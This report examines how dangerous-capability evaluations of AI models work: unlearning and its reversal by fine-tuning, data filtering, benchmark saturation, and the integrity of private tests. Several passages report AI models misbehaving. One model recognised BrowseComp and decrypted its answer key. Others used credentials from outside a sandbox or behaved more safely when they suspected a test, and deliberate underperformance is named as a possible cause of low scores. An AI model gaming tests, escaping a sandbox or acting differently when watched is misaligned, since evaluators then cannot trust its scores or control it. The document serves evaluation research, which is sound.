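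Later work supports that suspicion. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. It scored 29.9 per cent on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 64.4 per cent for the original. Light fine-tuning on unrelated material raised its score to 61.6 per cent. That material couldn't have taught it the answers, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the model.

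Recovery is harder to interpret when the fine-tuning material covers the same subject as the test, because the model may be learning the facts afresh. To address this, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts and tested them on others that nobody could guess from the first group. The models regained 88 per cent of the accuracy they had before unlearning, which suggests that they had retained the facts. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) also recovered WMDP knowledge by fine-tuning on a small amount of related material.

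A method can lower a model's danger score without altering its stored knowledge. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirects Zephyr-7B's activations while the model runs and leaves its weights unchanged. Accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell from 43.1 to 26.5 per cent, while MMLU accuracy fell by less than a point. Anyone who can switch off the redirection can restore the original model. For methods that do change the weights, *K-Bench* (2026) criticises the common assumption that a set of questions and answers is enough to detect any knowledge left behind.

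Li and colleagues argued that a company that keeps its weights private can apply unlearning last, after any fine-tuning by customers. They didn't claim that RMU would survive fine-tuning, and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that helped create WMDP, acknowledged in its newsletter that the method therefore doesn't protect open-weight models. Keeping weights private doesn't fully solve the problem either, because Łucki and colleagues found prompts that raised the unlearned model's score to 53.9 per cent. They needed access to the model's internals to find these prompts, which makes the attack harder for an ordinary customer.

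### Leaving the text out of pretraining

Developers can instead try to keep a model from learning the hazardous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text.

The researchers built the filter by having a language model extract key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. They flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. A looser version added a second check in the final phase of training, where a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. This version removed about 5 per cent of that phase's documents instead of 9. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing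 power used for training.

The filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects. Their biology scores were close to chance when O'Brien and colleagues scored each answer separately, without showing the model the other options. Filtering differed most from unlearning in how well it resisted fine-tuning. Several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer can usually undo earlier safeguards, but the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, which scrambles activations on hazardous text much as RMU does. It lowered multiple-choice scores more than filtering did, but fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it.

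This is much better evidence of removal than a low score alone, but it comes from small models. The unfiltered model scored only about 50 per cent on WMDP's biology questions, and a larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the remaining training data. The filter was also unusually well matched to the test, because its key terms came from the papers behind WMDP's questions. It may have removed less of the hazardous knowledge that WMDP doesn't cover.

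Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. A filtered model with web search could therefore be more capable than its score on a closed-book test suggests. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the passage without the model's help, so the added risk may be small when the information is easy to find. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied passages.

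By 2025, several leading developers had said that they filtered their pretraining data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result.

### Two explanations for the same score

Suppose a model truly scores 80 per cent on a test with four options per question. A developer then suppresses its knowledge on 60 per cent of the items, chosen regardless of difficulty, and the model guesses on those. It still gets 80 per cent of the untouched items right and a quarter of the suppressed ones:

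0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 25 = 32 + 15 = 47 per cent

A model that knew 29 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest would also score 47 per cent, so a tester can't tell from the score which of these models they have.

If a model's true score is p, suppression affects a share s of the items, and guessing on those items succeeds at rate g, the observed score is (1 − s)·p + s·g. Solving for s gives a rough measure of suppression. In the experiment by Łucki and colleagues, the fall from 64.4 to 29.9 corresponds to suppression on about 88 per cent of the items. After fine-tuning on unrelated material, that share was about 7 per cent.

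The guessing rate can be well above 25 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on WMDP's biology questions. At that guessing rate, the suppressed model in the example would score about 60. They therefore also used a subset of 868 questions that other models could not answer from the options alone.

The researchers had a similar problem when they trained some filtered models on deliberately false biology texts. They expected this to suppress the knowledge further, but it often raised the scores. They suspect the texts taught the models cues for picking the right option.

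A fall from 80 to 47 is a real reduction in risk if people can reach the model only through an API, can't fine-tune it and can't find a jailbreak that restores the knowledge. They then get the help of a weaker model, even though the knowledge is still in the weights. If the developer releases the weights, or someone steals them, an attacker may be able to restore the model that scores 80.

The most useful further test is to fine-tune the model briefly on unrelated text and run the questions again. A return to nearly 80 would show that the knowledge was only suppressed. A score that stays at 47 is some evidence of removal, though a better recovery method might still succeed. If the tester uses related text, the questions should cover facts that the text doesn't contain, as in Deeb and Roger's experiment.

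New, unpublished questions on the same subject would also show whether training had affected the model's performance on the public questions much more than on the subject as a whole. That must have happened if the model scored 47 on the public questions and 80 on equally difficult new ones. Outsiders can write such questions, but they usually need the developer's cooperation to run the fine-tuning test on a closed model.

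### Refusals and results before safeguards

A model can also score low because it refuses to answer, even when it is scored by its most probable answer letter. Łucki and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B to refuse questions on WMDP's topics and scored it this way. It got 27.9 per cent on biology, slightly less than the RMU version, and fine-tuning brought it back to 57.3 per cent. Refusal training, like unlearning, had lowered the score without removing most of the knowledge.

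For this reason, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, ask developers to publish results from before and after they apply safeguards. The earlier result estimates what an attacker could get by defeating the safeguards or stealing the weights. The later one shows how well the safeguards work for a model behind an API. A model that is dangerous without safeguards but reliably refuses harmful requests with them might be acceptable behind an API but not as an open-weight release. Readers could not see this if the developer reported only the refusals.

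Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports and found that OpenAI had given results for its o1 model both with and without safeguards. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with safeguards. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude but did not state how often they still refused requests. Meta described some cybersecurity tests as run "without guardrails", but the models in those tests still refused some requests. Outside evaluators mostly tested models with safeguards, perhaps because companies gave them no other versions.

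Bowen and colleagues also tested four models themselves. They used WMDP's chemistry questions to measure knowledge, then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied. Their summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), gives these results:

| Model | Accuracy on WMDP chemistry | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
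| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

o1 and GPT-4o look equally risky when judged only on knowledge, but GPT-4o complied far more often. The comparison is only an illustration, because Bowen and colleagues had no access to the models without safeguards. They assumed that WMDP's questions were too mild to trigger refusals. If one of the models had refused some questions, its accuracy would understate its knowledge.

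Developers now have more ways to test models without refusals. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of Mythos Preview, without the usual safeguards, in a trial of the model's help with virology protocols. SecureBio's "railfree" versions of OpenAI's models served a similar purpose.

But a version that never refuses may still have had its hazardous knowledge suppressed by unlearning or filtered out of its pretraining data. To report a score from before unlearning, the developer needs to save a copy of the model before that step. If the pretraining data was filtered, no earlier copy has the missing knowledge, so the developer would have to train a second model on the unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues did this with small models, but doing so with a leading model would be very expensive. A developer could more realistically publish what it filtered and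 test whether the filtered model can use the information when someone supplies it.

### Whether familiar questions give the test away

A model might also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Public items could make this more likely, since the model may have seen them, or descriptions of them, in training.

The clearest example comes from BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information on the web. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred from a question's unusual structure that it might be part of a test, then went through benchmarks by name and identified the right one. It then found the test's code online and decrypted the answers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* and Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*. The model could not have named the test if nobody had published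 anything about it. But a private test could also contain questions whose structure leads a model to infer that it is being tested.

BrowseComp isn't a danger test, and recognising it raised the model's score slightly. Anthropic later lowered the model's best single-agent score from 83.97 to 83.73 per cent to correct for three more unintended solutions.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models and found, according to a summary in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), that their detection of tests largely follows the format of the benchmark. If so, a secret four-option quiz may be almost as recognisable as a published one. Both papers also attribute detection to instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, rather than to size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) had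 found that awareness rises with size, so it isn't clear whether larger models will detect tests more often.

Knowing how tests work can also change a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an experiment that fine-tuned models on invented documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks without mentioning that they might be in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites the same finding. This is a reason to be somewhat cautious about publishing a test's design as well as its items. However, the experiment measured how safely the models behaved, so it doesn't show that they would get fewer hard biology questions right.

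Evidence is mixed on whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. In open-weight reasoning models, adding or removing statements of this awareness from the reasoning had little effect on the answers. But in Kimi K2.5, such statements increased refusals on a safety test called FORTRESS. If they also increased refusals on a danger test that counts refusals as failures, awareness would lower the score.

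No published study appears to have compared how often models recognise public and private versions of the same danger test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) now makes this possible by providing a way to measure how recognisable individual tests are, and it works with any test built for the Inspect harness. WMDP's 122 withheld biology questions would be a natural place to start, because they share a format and subject with the published ones. The comparison would be imperfect, since the withheld questions are more hazardous and a model might recognise them as a test for that reason alone.

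## How long a shared test keeps separating models

A test stops being useful for comparing leading models once they can all pass it, even if no answers have leaked and no items are faulty. This ceiling effect is called saturation. No model can score above 100 per cent, so scores bunch together near that limit even when the models differ in ability.

Suppose model B's odds of solving any task are three times model A's, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If A solves 50 per cent of the tasks, its odds are 1 and B's are 3, so B solves 75 per cent. On a 40-task test, A would solve about 20 tasks and B about 30. If the tasks are easier and A solves 95 per cent of them, its odds are 19 and B's are 57, so B solves 98.3 per cent. On 40 of these tasks, A would solve 38 and B a little over 39. B's odds are still three times A's, but the expected gap has shrunk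 from about 10 tasks to a little over 1. For the expected gap to reach two standard errors, an evaluator would need about 28 of the harder tasks or about 240 of the easier ones.

A model can score highly on a public test because it has become more capable or because the answers were in its training data (contamination). A new test of equal difficulty would distinguish the two, since a model that had only memorised answers would do worse on it. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reports that Claude went from solving under a quarter of InterCode CTF, a public set of hacking challenges designed for high-school competitions, to solving nearly all of it in less than a year. Anthropic wrote extra challenges that it could be sure weren't in the training data, and concluded that the improvement was real.

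The remedies differ too. New items of the same difficulty can repair a contaminated test, but a saturated one needs harder items.

### Cybench from 2025 to 2026

Cybench, the set of 40 hacking-competition tasks, has a well-documented history because Anthropic ran it on one model after another. These figures come from the company's own system cards, since secondary accounts give different scores for some of the same models:

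| Model | Tasks run | Average score on one attempt | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34 | – | 15 tasks (44%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | 60% | Above 80%, with 30 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39 | 82% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 93% | About 100%, with 30 attempts |

The first result dates from February 2025. Anthropic didn't state how many attempts the 15 successes took, and it said that it did not base its assessment of the danger on Cybench. Later that year, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reported a gain of roughly 20 percentage points over earlier models, both with one attempt and with many.

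Comparisons within the table need some care. Anthropic first scored Opus 4.5 at 82 per cent on 39 tasks, but the card for Opus 4.6 lists the same model at 79 per cent on 37. Even dropping two tasks that Opus 4.5 always solved would have lowered its average only to about 81 per cent, so something else about the tasks or the test conditions must have changed.

In February 2026, Anthropic declared Cybench saturated. Opus 4.6 could solve practically every task within 30 attempts, so the 7 per cent of single attempts that failed were mostly on tasks it could sometimes solve. It had also saturated Anthropic's other hacking tests, and Anthropic wrote that "we can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression". Opus 4.6 still failed many of the hardest tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it in manual testing, so the benchmarks were too easy to show the limits of its ability.

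Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview could score at most seven points higher than Opus 4.6 on Cybench, although Anthropic described "a striking leap" in its scores on many benchmarks. The newsletter writer kenhuangus reports that Mythos Preview solved every Cybench task on every attempt, and quotes Anthropic's judgement that the test is "no longer sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities".

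In a post about Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic explained that tests from outside the company allow comparisons between models and help it check that it isn't "simply teaching to our own tests". When an outside test no longer separates models, a developer that relies on its own harder tests instead loses some of that check.

### CyberGym and the biology tests

CyberGym, which tests whether models can trigger known software flaws, initially left more room for improvement. GPT-5 scored 22 per cent in the original paper's experiments, and Anthropic reported 66 per cent for Opus 4.6 on a single attempt. Mythos Preview then scored 83 per cent, according to kenhuangus.

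An 83 may already be close to the highest meaningful score. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that about 5 per cent of the tasks have descriptions too vague to identify the flaw, and Epoch AI suspects that the real ceiling is lower than this implies. The instructions don't make it very clear that the model has to trigger the described flaw and no other. When any crash counts, leading models succeed more than 95 per cent of the time, so many of the remaining failures may come from triggering the wrong flaw. Ding and Wu's finding of inconsistent materials in 22 per cent of the tasks also suggests a lower ceiling.

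The score of a single model has also changed. Epoch AI raised its figure for Opus 4.6 by eight points, to 74 per cent, to match a note in a later Anthropic card. That increase is about half the apparent gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

In biology, developers have used "saturated" more loosely. Anthropic ran four parts of LAB-Bench on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and set its threshold at human performance on all four. It then called the test saturated and stopped treating it as a valid way to rule out danger. That was sensible, because comparison with a human baseline can't rule out danger in a model that scores above it. But such a test may still separate models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also passed the human baseline on the Virology Capabilities Test, yet the best score Ho and Berg knew of months later was still less than half the maximum.

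GPT-4 already did well on WMDP's biology questions when the test was released, which left little room for later models to score higher. Laurent and colleagues wrote a harder successor to LAB-Bench, which restored some room for scores to rise.

### Whether publication shortens a test's life

Publishing a test can shorten how long it separates models, because answers leak into training data and developers can practise on similar tasks. But if publication were the main reason tests saturate so quickly, unpublished tests of similar difficulty should take much longer to saturate.

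The UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests are a useful comparison because the institute doesn't disclose their details. It sorts the tasks into four levels by the experience a human would need, and usually runs each task ten times per model. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed apprentice-level tasks a little over 10 per cent of the time in early 2024 and about 50 per cent by late 2025. The first model to complete an expert-level task, which typically requires more than ten years of experience, appeared in 2025.

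By May 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had saturated that suite, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The institute had been using it to estimate how quickly the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling. Its estimate was every eight months in November 2025 and every 4.7 months in February 2026. The two new models were well ahead of even the faster trend, but the suite had too few hard tasks to measure how far ahead.

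The institute's two simulated networks, the 32-step corporate one and the industrial one (called Cooling Tower), lasted somewhat longer. Human experts would need about 20 hours for the first. The Decoder gives these counts of complete attacks:

| Version of Mythos Preview | Corporate network | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 3 of 10 attempts | 0 of 10 attempts |
| Version given to Anthropic's partners | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

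No other model had completed Cooling Tower. A model had now reached the end of both ranges, so they were close to exhausted as a test of how far a model could get. They could still measure reliability, though ten attempts measure it poorly. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 26 to 88 per cent, and a gap as large as six against three would arise by chance more than a third of the time.

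Anthropic's private network challenges require a model to explore several connected machines and break into them. In February 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved none of four, even with 30 attempts at each. It recorded the first unassisted success by a Claude model with Opus 4.5, and reported that Opus 4.6 had solved all five that Anthropic ran. The set changed a little between system cards, but Claude models went from solving none of the challenges to solving all of them in the same twelve months that Cybench took to saturate.

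The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, on which people with doctorates scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. According to AISI, models first beat the biology experts in early 2024, and by late 2025 they exceeded that baseline by 60 per cent, which means a score of about 61 per cent. Keeping the questions private didn't prevent this, but the questions could still separate better models from worse ones.

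Nobody seems to have compared a published test with an unpublished one of matched difficulty, so the size of any effect from publication is unknown. The best evidence that difficulty matters more than publication comes from giving the same model both kinds of test. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 had improved on both Cybench and a private set of 23 challenges from Irregular, a company that tests AI for security risks. The model still scored almost zero on the hardest private challenges, so their difficulty kept them useful, while the easier private ones were already becoming less useful.

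A test can also become easier because models get better tools. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reused challenges from a study in which people worked with the chatbots of August 2025. Those people had eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges. In April 2026, Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself, solved every challenge in under an hour for a total of less than $20. The newer models were better, and they worked directly on the computer instead of advising someone else. The researchers concluded that future tests need active defenders who can detect an attack and respond, which makes the tests much more expensive to build. The UK institute is building such tests too.

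### How near-ceiling tests hid a difference

Saturation caused a practical dispute over Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted access to the model because of its hacking ability, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on many of the tests used to compare them. The commentary *How good is Mythos?* described the two as "clearly tied on all evaluations". If that was right, Anthropic's restrictions looked hard to justify, since OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5 without a catastrophe.

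In June 2026, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from large gains on tests where models still had room to improve, including the UK institute's networks, ExploitGym, and ExploitBench, a new benchmark similar to ExploitGym. ExploitBench gives partial credit for 16 levels of control over the target, so it can separate two models even when neither takes full control.

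Epoch AI gives two reasons why the difference had been hard to see. Scores on several of the original tests were close to the maximum, and some evaluators had tested the earlier of two versions of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Harder tests alone wouldn't have settled the argument, because the claim that the models were tied was based partly on results from that earlier version.

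A private benchmark from the security company XBOW shows how a real difference can look small when scores are near the maximum. XBOW reports odds instead of percentages. In the chart that The Decoder describes, Mythos Preview found about 11 flaws for each one it missed, and GPT-5.5 about 7.5. Mythos Preview therefore missed nearly 30 per cent fewer flaws, but as percentages the scores are roughly 92 and 88, which most readers would call a tie.

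The index is itself uncertain. The 90 per cent interval for Mythos Preview's lead over the trend is 3 to 13 months, which overlaps with GPT-5.5's interval of 1 to 5 months. Epoch AI also had to estimate the highest achievable score on each test. For ExploitGym, it chose 65 per cent after the test's developers said that only 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws in it allow the required attack. If OpenAI used a similar mix of tasks, the 48.5 per cent it later reported for GPT-6 Cyber would be about three-quarters of that maximum, so ExploitGym may not separate leading models for very long either.

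Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark that used source code to test how well models find flaws, as opposed to exploiting them. It instead used the number of serious flaws reported by 21 organisations, which was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May. The rise coincided with Mythos Preview's release, but also with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic for companies to search their code. An older model might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI could therefore be much more confident about the model's gains in exploiting flaws than about its gains in finding them.

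### What a saturated test can still do

A harder test often can't replace an easier one entirely, because weaker models all score near zero on the harder one. CyScenarioBench, from Irregular, requires a model to complete whole attacks. In figures Epoch AI collected, Mythos 5 scored 36.7 per cent, Mythos Preview 29.2 and Opus 4.8 16.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored zero. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* cautions that each developer's scores rest on different tasks, although Irregular told Epoch AI that the numbers are comparable. Two models that score zero could still differ a great deal, and Cybench, an easier test, might show which is stronger.

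This makes old tests useful for screening small and open-weight models. They are cheap to run, and a low score on an easy test is more reassuring than a low score on a hard one, provided nobody has suppressed the model's ability. But old tests eventually stop being useful for these models too. AISI put the gap between the best open and closed models at four to eight months. If the gap stayed the same, the best open-weight models would have reached Opus 4.6's level on Cybench between about June and October 2026. Smaller models that run on ordinary computers would take longer.

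A saturated test can also show that a developer has reached a level that others passed earlier. If a company reports 93 per cent on Cybench under Anthropic's conditions, its model is roughly as capable on these tasks as Opus 4.6 was in February 2026. A regulator could then ask whether the company has at least the safeguards that Anthropic thought necessary at that point. This evidence weakens as the test ages, because later models have had more chances to train on published solutions. A later model's high score should therefore be checked on new tasks before anyone treats the two models as equally capable.

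An unexpected fall in score can also be informative. If a developer's previous model solved nearly all of Cybench and its new one solves 60 per cent, the likely explanations are a broken harness, refusals or deliberate underperformance, since such a large real loss of ability would be unusual.

Evaluators can keep using saturated tasks by measuring how much each success costs. In Axios, Armadin's David Slater argues that future tests should record how much effort or money an attack takes, and evaluators can do the same with old tasks. When Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5 thirty attempts at each CyberGym task, attempts cost $1.53 on average, and successful ones averaged $0.81. Two models that both solve every task can still differ tenfold in cost, which would matter to an attacker with thousands of targets.

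## Tests kept private by developers, evaluators and governments

When public tests become too easy for leading models, developers rely more on tests that outsiders can't read. A developer may write such a test itself, use one from a specialist company, or let a government run its own. Knowing who wrote the test items, who ran them and who decided who sees the results helps readers judge how far to trust a score.

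### Tests that developers write for themselves

The company that builds an in-house test usually also runs it on its own models, as Anthropic did with CVE Rediscovery, which tests whether a model can find published software flaws. Help Net Security describes the rise from Opus 5.5's 81.3 per cent to Mythos 5.2's 89.6 as a 10.2 per cent relative increase. It is equally accurate to say that Mythos 5.2 missed 44 per cent fewer flaws, which sounds like much more progress. To judge which description is fairer, a reader would have to examine the extra flaws Mythos 5.2 found, about 150 of them, and see whether they were serious, which is impossible from the two percentages alone.

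Keeping this test private would do little to prevent contamination because, as with CyberGym, the flaws were already public. If Mythos 5.2 has more recent training data than Opus 5.5, that data may describe more of the flaws.

Some evidence from outside the company points the same way. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in searches for flaws in the browser. But Mozilla has worked closely with Anthropic all year, and searching a live program doesn't provide a fixed set of test items for comparing another company's model. Anthropic also reports a security firm's claim that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found were missed by every other leading model the firm tested. Because the firm is unnamed, outsiders can't ask which models it tested or how thoroughly.

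Anthropic's in-house tests of behaviour raise a similar problem. In one, it ran models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where a model could complete most tasks only by escaping. Mythos 5.1 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 21 per cent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent. Better training could explain the fall, but Anthropic also found that the 5.2 models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, so they may have behaved better partly because they recognised the test. Outsiders who don't have the scenarios can't rewrite them to look more like ordinary work and run them again, so they have to rely on Anthropic's own further checks, which include monitoring during training and reviews of transcripts from inside the company.

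Private tests matter more when a company uses them to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. In its September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model had reached its CB-1 threshold because it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of CB-2, which requires a model to functionally replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon. Both thresholds are written descriptions, so someone at the company has to decide what score on a biology test corresponds to "functionally replacing" an expert. In its summary of these judgements, Anthropic cites outside testing by METR on automated AI research, but none on biology.

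Outsiders can check a conclusion like this without seeing the developer's test items, by running their own tests on the same model. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and an evaluator called Frontier Design all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. A few bad items in the developer's test matter less if an outsider's results agree with the developer's. If the results disagree, someone has to examine both tests to find out which is wrong.

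### Tests from outside evaluators

The security-testing company Irregular wrote the 23 private hacking challenges that Anthropic used to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic reported the results in its own system card, so the public relies on the company being tested to learn how often the model succeeded and roughly what kind of challenges it faced. With 23 challenges, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

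Comparing results across companies is even harder, as the disagreement between Anthropic and Irregular over CyScenarioBench scores shows. Scores on different tasks could still be comparable if Irregular matched the tasks for difficulty, but outsiders can't tell whether they are without a list of the tasks and each model's result on them.

Nobody has written about the items in a private test from an evaluator like Irregular, so an agent that searches the web for a solution should find nothing. Private items can also more closely resemble the harmful activity. A private test can include questions like the 122 on biology that Li and colleagues dropped from the public part of WMDP as too sensitive. A private hacking test can imitate a particular kind of company network without giving attackers something to practise on.

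An evaluator can keep its test items private and still publish comparable results. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, writes its own tests, runs each new release on them and publishes every result. It says on its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* that it keeps the items private so that they stay out of training data. Two of its tests cover 54 models each and estimate the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will get help with a chemical or biological weapon. For chemical weapons, the estimate was 5.7 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These are tests of safeguards, but an evaluator could report tests of ability in the same way.

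The promise to publish every result is useful because an evaluator could otherwise omit results that embarrass a client. Readers can partly check whether the promise is kept by looking for recent models that have no report, but they can't check whether the test items are good. The items also aren't entirely secret, because Gray Swan gets its attacks from public competitions and the competitors know what they wrote.

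### How private items reach the developer

Evaluators can keep a test secret from the public more easily than from the company whose model they are testing. When an evaluator uses the company's API, the company receives every test item in readable form, and if it logs its traffic, it has a copy of the test. If the evaluator uses an account in its own name, the company can also tell whose questions they are.

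A log of a question-and-answer test contains the questions but not the answer key. The developer would still have to work out the answers, which its own experts or a stronger model could often do. A log of a hacking test can reveal much more, because the agent's commands and the target's replies all pass through the model. If the attempt succeeded, the log includes a full solution and usually the flag.

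Grading can also reveal test items to another company. An evaluator that uses a commercial language model to grade open-ended answers sends that model the question, the answer and often the rubric. The grading model's developer then receives the most sensitive part of the test, even if the evaluator never tests that developer's models.

Developers could train on private test items by accident if logged test conversations enter a training set. Suppose that each time an evaluator tests a model, there is a 5 per cent chance (an invented figure) that the developer later trains on the logs. After tests of four of the same company's models, the chance that the company has trained on the items at least once is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. If the evaluator tests four models from each of five companies, the chance that at least one company has trained on the items is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per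 cent. That company's next model would then look more capable than its rivals on this test because it had been trained on the items.

There appears to be no documented case of a developer training on an evaluator's private danger test. But an outsider would struggle to detect this without access to the logs or the training data, so the lack of documented cases is only mildly reassuring.

Evaluators can avoid the developer's servers by running an open-weight model elsewhere, but the largest such models need a lot of hardware. Hansen reports in *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* that NIST looked for companies to host these models for CAISI and specified that the hosts should not retain inference data, which would include the prompts. This requirement would help protect test items, since a hosting company receives them just as a developer would, though NIST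 didn't give that as its reason.

CAISI's agreements with developers allow it to test closed models in classified environments, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. If the developer installs its model inside such an environment, the test items can stay there, but the developer has to trust the government with its model. Some technical methods aim to protect both the test and the model.

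### Who pays the evaluator

*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* criticizes companies that write their own hidden test prompts and have their own experts judge the answers. It accepts that hidden prompts may reduce contamination, but argues that they introduce two other risks. One is a conflict of interest, because these companies often do business with the developers whose models they rank. The other is biased judging, because the experts have their own preferences, and if the company also sells training data, a model trained on that data will tend to give answers that match those preferences.

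To see how the bias would work, suppose a firm employs ten bicycle mechanics to write example answers to repair questions, which it sells to a developer as training data. The same mechanics then grade several models on a private repair test. The developer's model has learned from their answers to check the chain before the sprocket and to use their favourite terms. The mechanics therefore give it higher marks than an equally good model that learned from someone else, even though nobody has acted dishonestly or leaked a test question.

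This argument applies better to general rankings than to dangerous-capability tests. On a general ranking, a high score helps the developer sell its model, so favouritism and judging bias both push a client's score up. On a danger test, judging bias would still raise the score of a client's model trained on the evaluator's data, but an evaluator that wanted to please the client would usually want to lower the score. It could do so most easily by testing less thoroughly, since weak elicitation is not obvious from the result. Judging bias also matters less where a program does the scoring, for example by checking whether the model retrieved the flag in a hacking challenge, because the check is the same whoever trained the model.

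Some evaluators reply that private items are the only way to keep a test out of training data, and that they publish their methods and results. Gray Swan, for example, has a policy of reporting on every release. METR accepts free model access and computing credits from developers but no payment for its evaluations, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, developers can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. This gives even unpaid evaluators a reason not to annoy the companies they test.

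FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. OpenAI paid for much of the set and could see most of the problems and solutions, but many people learned this only after OpenAI announced a high score on it. Epoch AI replied that OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, and that Epoch AI was preparing a held-out set that OpenAI couldn't see. A held-out set is better protection because it doesn't depend on a developer's promise not to train on the problems.

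### Errors that only the holder can find

In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Specialist mathematicians had written the problems, and developers had been reporting scores on them for well over a year. FrontierMath doesn't test for dangerous capabilities, and some of the errors may not have changed any scores. But the correction suggests that a private test can contain many errors even when experts write it and a careful organisation maintains it.

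Published tests have many faults too, but outsiders can look for them, as Ding and Wu did with CyberGym. The holder of a private test has to look for faults itself. Epoch AI did so and announced what it found, although this made its earlier results look worse. A developer with a private biology test has less reason to look for faults and announce them, and outsiders wouldn't know if it didn't.

Errors in the answer key of a test for dangerous capabilities usually make a model look safer. Suppose a private test has 100 items, 15 of which have the wrong key, and a model knows the answers to 80 per cent of them. It scores about 68, because it earns nothing for right answers to the faulty items. If the developer adds safeguards at a score of 75, the errors keep the model below the threshold. A developer that bases its threshold on human experts' scores is partly protected, because the experts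 lose marks on the same faulty items, but one that picks a number in advance is not.

An outside reviewer could find many of these faults even if the test stays private. The holder could show the items to two or three independent specialists under a confidentiality agreement and publish their verdict, much as Reed and colleagues suggested for sensitive elicitation methods. A few more people would then know the items, but that seems minor compared with a wrong decision about a dangerous model.

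### Executive Order 14409 and its classified benchmark

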